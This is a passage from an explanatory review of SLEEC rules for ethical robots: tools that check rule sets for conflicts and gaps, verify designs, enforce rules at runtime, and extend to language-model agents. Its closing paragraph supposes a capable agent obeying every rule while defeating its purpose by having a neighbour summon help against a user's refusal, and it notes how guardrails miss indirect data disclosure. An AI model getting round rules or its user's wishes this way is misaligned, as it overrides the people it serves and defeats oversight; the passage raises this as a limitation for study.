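These figures add up to 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. More than half were insufficiencies, which FDR's comparison of pairs does not check for, and each of the nine rule sets had at least one. The participants had to argue about some of them, such as whether it is bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. They repaired faults by adding a rule in 60% of cases and deleting one in only 10%.

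The participants co-wrote the paper but did not develop the tool, and they judged for themselves which faults were genuine. This probably matters more for insufficiencies than for conflicts, which anyone can check against the text of the rules.

Each analysis took less than a minute on a laptop. The solver treats times as numbers in its formulas instead of stepping through every tock, which avoids the multiplication of states that slows FDR. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies LEGOS-SLEEC to a system that monitors patients. The tool found a conflict that arises if a patient restricts their consent while the system is monitoring them outdoors. The new consent requires the system to stop, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring their vital signs.

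### Where whole-set analysis falls short

LEGOS-SLEEC detects a conflict only when something already blocks a rule's response at the moment the rule is triggered. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it misses conflicts in which the block comes later, from something another rule forces the agent to do.

A cleaning robot could run into this problem with three rules. After it sprays a chemical, it must not open the window for six minutes. If the user asks, it must open the window within five minutes. If it detects a spill, it must spray within three minutes. Suppose it sprays at minute 0, and at minute 2 the user asks for the window to be opened and the robot detects a spill. The first ban ends at minute 6, and the robot must open the window by minute 7. But it must also spray again by minute 5, which bans opening the window until at least minute 8.

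The results also depend on a correct translation into logic. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) reports translating the same SLEEC rule sets for a different solver, cvc5, and finding "a few soundness bugs" in the translation that LEGOS-SLEEC used. Such bugs can make a tool give wrong answers, and their discovery led to several rounds of repairs in both tools. Feng and colleagues had published a proof that their translation was correct, so it was useful that somebody else tried to reproduce the results.

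A correct report of an insufficiency may still not help much with repairing the rules. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) tested a new version of the tool in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that lists the rules mentioning the events in a concern, and all four participants worked faster with it. The list helped when it contained three rules, but with nine it was little better than reading the whole rule set. Kolyakov and colleagues say these explanations still need improvement.

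### Richer timing and automatic tests

In *SLEECinFRET*, Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2026) instead extend FRET, a program in which engineers write requirements in restricted English. Engineers have used FRET in aerospace, robotics and medical devices, according to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026). The extension accepts SLEEC rules alongside ordinary engineering requirements and translates the rules using the logical analysis by Troquard and colleagues.

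It offers much more control over timing than the "within" of Getir Yaman's language. A rule can use "always", "never", "until" or "after", and can apply only while the system is in a particular mode. This would help in the case of the bystander who refuses to be filmed, because a rule could forbid filming until that person agrees, without an arbitrary time limit.

The tool also checks whether a set of requirements is realizable, meaning that some implementation could satisfy them all whatever happens in its environment. This is stricter than consistency. For example, "if A, open the window" and "if B, keep it shut" are consistent because both can be satisfied when only A is true, but they are not realizable if A and B can be true together.

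Mirani and colleagues describe a nursing home that forbids opening windows in freezing weather. Its robot has to open a window when a resident asks, unless the resident is undressed. The tool reports that no robot can satisfy both requirements if a dressed resident asks on a freezing day. After Mirani and colleagues added the weather to the robot's rule, the requirements passed, and the tool generated 13 test cases from them. Each test is a short history with the expected verdict, which engineers can use on a finished system. Mirani and colleagues believe that no earlier tool could generate tests from SLEEC rules.

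SLEECinFRET does not check for redundancy or insufficiency and does not support fallbacks with "otherwise". Its developers plan to add the missing checks or connect it to other tools that have them.

| | FDR on pairs | LEGOS-SLEEC | SLEECinFRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conflicts among three or more rules** | No | Most types | Yes, through realizability |
| **Redundancy** | Between two rules | Across the whole set | No |
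| **Insufficiency** | No | For listed concerns | No |
| **Fallbacks with "otherwise"** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Test generation** | No | No | Yes |

### Situations that nobody listed

All of these tools work from what people have written down. Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that nobody can write a set of rules that covers what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Calinescu and colleagues cite this as showing how hard it is to decide when a SLEEC rule set, with all its exceptions, is sufficient.

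This method makes an incomplete rule set especially hard to notice. If a situation triggers no rule, the agent may do whatever its designers built it to do, and a conformance check will find no violation. LEGOS-SLEEC can reveal such a gap only if one of the listed concerns describes it. Adding concerns takes little computing time, so the main limit is how many situations people think of. Developers therefore have a practical reason to consult carers and users as well as ethicists and lawyers, since someone who has found an unconscious patient on the floor is more likely to ask what the robot would do in that situation.

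## From a verified model to a system in use: sensors, learning and language models

FDR checks the repaired rules against a model of the agent, so a successful check verifies only the design. That result extends to the robot in somebody's bedroom only if the robot's sensors, motors and code behave as the model assumes.

### What the conformance checks found

Getir Yaman and colleagues check an agent only against rules whose events all appear in its model. This left out most of the rules in both case studies:

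| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules left after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the model | 2 | 5 |
| Rules violated | 1 | 1 |
| Reported checking time | 14 seconds for 2 rules | 863 seconds for 4 rules |

They leave out a rule when the model lacks either its trigger or its response. Ignoring a rule whose trigger is missing does no harm, because the rule never applies. But if the response is missing, the agent cannot obey the rule once something triggers it, which is surely a reason to worry about the rule. For example, the dressing robot's rule about culturally appropriate clothing applies when dressing begins. The robot's model contains that event, but has none for the response, dressing the user in a particular item. The robot would therefore fail some of the users this rule was meant for, but the failure does not appear among the violations.

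The drone broke a rule about its battery. When the battery becomes critical, the drone must fly home, unless a person is nearby and the temperature is above a set maximum, in which case it must sound its alarm. As designed, the drone flew home without looking again for people, so the engineers had to change the design.

The drone's other rule was the five-minute ban on flying home after an alarm. The design violated an early version of this rule by flying home with a critical battery. The experts later limited the ban to drones with a charged battery, so the design passed with no change to the drone's behaviour. Changing the rule may well have been sensible, since a drone that cannot fly home may come down on somebody.

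The dressing robot's violation came from a conflict between a formal rule and the robot's design. If a dressing attempt stops early, the robot has two minutes to agree on a second attempt with the user. If they do not agree and the user assents, it calls support. The formal rule also forbids a support call during those two minutes. An engineer had separately designed the robot to complete any support call within one minute, because of a requirement about falls. FDR found a run in which the user falls and assents to a call, and a dressing attempt then stops early. The design then requires the robot to complete the call within a minute, while the rule still forbids it.

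A domain expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, so the researchers relaxed it. But there is no obvious reason why a rule about a second attempt at dressing should delay help for someone who has fallen and wants it. The delay is a side effect of how a waiting rule blocks its other events in tock-CSP. The published rule about falls also sets a one-minute limit, so a slower design would break that rule unless the experts changed it too. Getir Yaman and colleagues do not report rechecking the design.

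Calinescu and colleagues give a simpler example, using an invented design for the home-care robot ALMI. The engineers have accidentally made the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. FDR finds a run in which the robot detects a person on the floor while fetching ingredients and calls for help after five minutes, although the rule allows only four. A tester could easily miss this error by never staging a fall while the robot is busy with another task.

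A successful check can also mean less than it appears to. The dressing robot passed the rule about falls, which Getir Yaman and colleagues explain as requiring the user's assent to a support call except in an emergency. The formal rule ends with `unless emergency` and gives no instruction for that case, so the robot does not have to call anybody and would comply even if it did nothing.

The same design opens the curtains after every fall, without checking whether the user is dressed. The curtain rule applies only when somebody asks for the curtains to be opened, so FDR would correctly report that the robot obeys it, even though a person who fell while half-dressed would lose the privacy the rule was written to protect.

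### What the proof assumes

Getir Yaman and colleagues assume that every measure is always available at once. They acknowledge that a thermometer reading is more certain than an inferred level of distress, but they take both as given in the proof.

Suppose an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains. She is "highly distressed", the phrase used in the English rule quoted in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), but the software that interprets her face and voice rates her distress as "medium". The robot refuses, as the formal rule requires. If the software missed one in ten cases of high distress, the robot would wrongly refuse one in ten of these requests, even though every refusal would follow the formal rule. Errors are more likely when a rule depends on several measures. If the robot judged dress and distress correctly 95% of the time each, and the errors were independent,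 it would judge both correctly only about 90% of the time.

Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities to the language so that it can represent uncertainty about the environment and the agent's decisions. A developer could then estimate how often the robot is likely to wrongly refuse someone. The estimate would require error rates measured on people like the robot's eventual users, because a detector tested on healthy volunteers might do much worse with people who have had a stroke.

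The model also contains assumptions about the physical world. One rule requires the robot to finish dressing the user within two minutes, or within 60 seconds if the room is below 17°C. In the model, dressing is an operation that takes a certain time and then reports that it has finished. The robot passed the check, so its design meets this rule if dressing takes no longer than the engineer assumed. Dressing a user with a stiff shoulder could take longer. Meeting the one-minute limit on support calls similarly depends on the telephone connecting in time.

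The running code also has to match the model. Calinescu and colleagues point out that existing tools can translate a verified RoboChart model into code automatically. This leaves much less room for human error, although the translator itself has to be correct. Automatic translation helps less with components that RoboChart does not describe in detail. ALMI, for example, combines its control software with AI components for perception, speech recognition and planning, and a proof about the control software does not show how often the speech recogniser mishears "no".

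Calinescu and colleagues list traceability, the mapping from norms to low-level actions, as an open problem. Their own example shows how easily it can fail. They had repaired ALMI's rule about falls so that the robot could call for help if the person on the floor was unresponsive. But their description of how to implement the repaired rule allows the robot to call only if the person assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, applies. An unconscious person cannot assent, so a programmer who followed this description would bring back the fault that the repair had removed. The description also gives smoke alarms a priority that is not in the formal rules.

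They also mention a mismatch of time scales. Consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot's sensors update several times a second. A measure such as `humanAssents` returns only yes or no, so an engineer has to decide when a "yes" given on Monday expires.

Finally, FDR can only check models small enough to search. Getir Yaman and colleagues ran their checks on a server with two terabytes of memory, and consider a checking time of 863 seconds acceptable before deployment. They warn that larger models may have too many states, particularly because FDR is not optimised for models that include time. They did not measure how checking time grows with the size of the agent's model, because they considered this outside the scope of their paper.

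As remedies, the group suggests leaving irrelevant detail out of the model or using theorem proving, simulation or testing. Theorem proving can cover every behaviour without listing each one, but the group describes it only as promising for this purpose. Simulation and testing can handle large systems, but they lack the exhaustive search that was the reason for using FDR.

### Systems that change after deployment

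All of this assumes that the agent does not change after the engineers model it. Getir Yaman and colleagues write that many autonomous systems learn and adapt in operation and therefore "cannot be fully verified at development time". For longer-term work, they propose checking an agent's decisions while it runs and having it generate new plans that comply with the rules.

Getir Yaman made a broader version of this point in an interview that the University of York published in November 2025. She said that AI systems change unpredictably over time and are very difficult to keep safe and secure as they evolve. She also said that large models can behave in unexpected ways, and that understanding and controlling this behaviour is still a research problem. She was describing AI safety in general, but both remarks apply to her own method, because FDR needs a fixed model and a robot that updates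 itself may no longer match the model the engineers checked.

The York group's published method still concentrates on designs. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026), a tutorial for a conference in May of that year, describes how to verify software design models, using the dressing robot as an example.

Norms can change, just as robots can. Calinescu and colleagues note that developers may not know a user's social or cultural preferences until the robot arrives in that person's home. They cite a 2025 paper by Partis, Getir Yaman and others on norm-aware workflow adaptation, and say that agents will have to move beyond fixed rule sets, recognise new information about norms and update their behaviour in response. They describe allowing such changes while keeping the guarantees from the original verification as an open challenge.

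They propose two ways to implement the rules in an agent that learns. The first is to label training data with the rules. ALMI's data would include falls where the user did and did not assent to a call for help, each marked to show whether the call was allowed. The second is to run the rules as guardrails, separate checks that block an action if a rule forbids it. Developers could then change a rule about consent without retraining the whole agent.

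Calinescu and colleagues report no tests of either proposal. Labelled data would probably help, since a model cannot easily learn a distinction that its examples do not show. But training makes correct behaviour more likely without proving that it will occur, and there is no diagram of the trained component for FDR to search. Guardrails are more promising for assurance because they do not depend on how the agent reached its decision. An engineer could verify the guardrail without having to verify the learned component.

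### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

A separate group, based mainly at the Gran Sasso Science Institute, has built and tested something close to this. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) introduced the approach, SLEEC@run.time, in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, using firefighting drones as the example. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, by the same researchers, applies it to a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals.

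The system runs alongside the robot's ordinary software. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions such as "the user is sleeping". A program then applies the rules to those conditions and returns any actions the rules require. The robot carries out those actions instead of whatever it had planned. The developers can replace the rules while the robot is running.

The researchers wrote nine rules and revised them after interviewing four academics who had published on SLEEC rules. They do not report interviewing patients or nurses. They then generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions, and the system chose the expected action in all of them. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is fast enough for conversation. In further tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses but stayed short for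 sets of realistic size.

These tests used simulated sensor readings and simulated actions. The researchers ran the test program on a small wheeled robot instead of the humanoid, partly to stop a real robot's perception from affecting the results. The 750 successes therefore show that the software evaluates the rules correctly, but not how often the robot would classify a patient as asleep when she was only resting her eyes.

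The group also tried one rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI. If the patient is not exercising, the rule has the robot wait a minute before showing the next exercise, with exceptions for patients who need encouragement or have physical problems. ARI chose the correct action for the conditions, but the researchers state that the prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute wait.

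Another obstacle to verifying rules with the York tools and then enforcing them with SLEEC@run.time is that the two groups interpret a series of exceptions differently. In the York language, the last exception that is true takes precedence. SLEEC@run.time follows the logical reading by Troquard and colleagues, in which the second exception modifies the first and so has no effect unless the first is also true.

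This makes no difference to the curtain rule, but it does to a rule about meals. The robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. If the patient is sleeping, it wakes them gently. If they are in REM sleep, it leaves them asleep and informs a nurse. If they are at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts the nurse. For a patient who is at risk, the two readings give these results:

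| Patient at risk of hypoglycaemia | York reading | SLEEC@run.time |
|---|---|---|
| **Awake** | Alert the nurse | Remind the patient to eat |
| **Asleep, but not in REM sleep** | Alert the nurse | Wake the patient within 5 minutes, or else alert the nurse |
| **In REM sleep** | Alert the nurse | Alert the nurse |

The robot's ordinary software might still raise an alarm for the patient who is awake, since it monitors glucose. But the rule does not require an alarm, and a reminder would have counted as the correct response in the 750 tests. The researchers defend a similar order in the exercise rule, where the robot checks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient. They say this avoids needless interruptions, and that the robot's main software should handle severe problems. But a proof under one reading does not apply to a robot that uses the other.

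*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that enforcement also fails if the rules are incomplete or if the robot does not carry out the required action. Both are likely to happen at some point in a busy rehabilitation centre.

Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, build the rules into the robot's own program instead. Each task has several versions, and the current conditions determine which one runs. For the curtain request, one version would open the curtains, one would refuse and explain, and one would give a warning before opening them. They have implemented this for a widely used robotics platform but report no test results. They describe work on implementing SLEEC rules as limited so far.

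### Language models and alignment

SLEEC researchers have mostly used language models to help people write and repair rules, as in SLEEC-LLM. None of the York group's case studies verifies an agent whose decisions come from a language model. Calinescu and colleagues want their process to cover such systems, and mention a telehealth chatbot that adapts its content and tone to a patient's culture and disabilities. But their worked example is ALMI, and they give no rules for the chatbot.

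Part of the difficulty is that FDR needs a finite model of what the agent can do in each state, and nobody can draw a useful RoboChart diagram of a large language model's reasoning. An engineer could instead model the language model as a component that may request any action at any time, put a guardrail around it, and verify that the guardrail blocks every forbidden request. This seems the most natural way to extend the method, because the proof would hold whatever the language model requested.

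A guardrail would work only for actions that it can recognise. One of the SLEEC@run.time rules forbids the robot to share medical data without the patient's consent. Blocking a command to send a patient's file is easy, but it is much harder to block a friendly remark to a visitor that the patient shouldn't eat cake, which reveals much the same information. To catch that remark, the guardrail would need to interpret ordinary speech, probably with another language model, and the proof would then depend on an unverified component.

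Getir Yaman's method covers a narrower problem than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It helps people decide what behaviour to require and check whether a design complies. It does not address how to train a model to reliably pursue a particular goal, or how to find out what goal a model has learned.

Companies that train language models also write down the behaviour they want, but largely as principles in ordinary prose, which the model has to interpret. These principles give the model some guidance in situations nobody listed, where a SLEEC rule set would not apply. But the developers lose the ability to search every case for a violation, because the meaning of the principles depends partly on the model's judgement.

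Proposals for AI with formal safety guarantees are closer to the York work. They generally require a precise specification, a model of the world and a proof that the system meets the specification within that model. SLEEC rules could supply part of the specification. But a general-purpose agent would need a model of everything it might affect, which is far more complex than a model of a bedroom with curtains and a telephone, and the dressing robot shows that much can go wrong even with the simpler model.

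A capable agent could also obey every rule while defeating the rules' purpose. If ALMI is forbidden to call emergency support because a conscious user has refused it, an agent determined to get help could ask a neighbour to call. No forbidden event would occur, but an ambulance would still come against the user's wishes.
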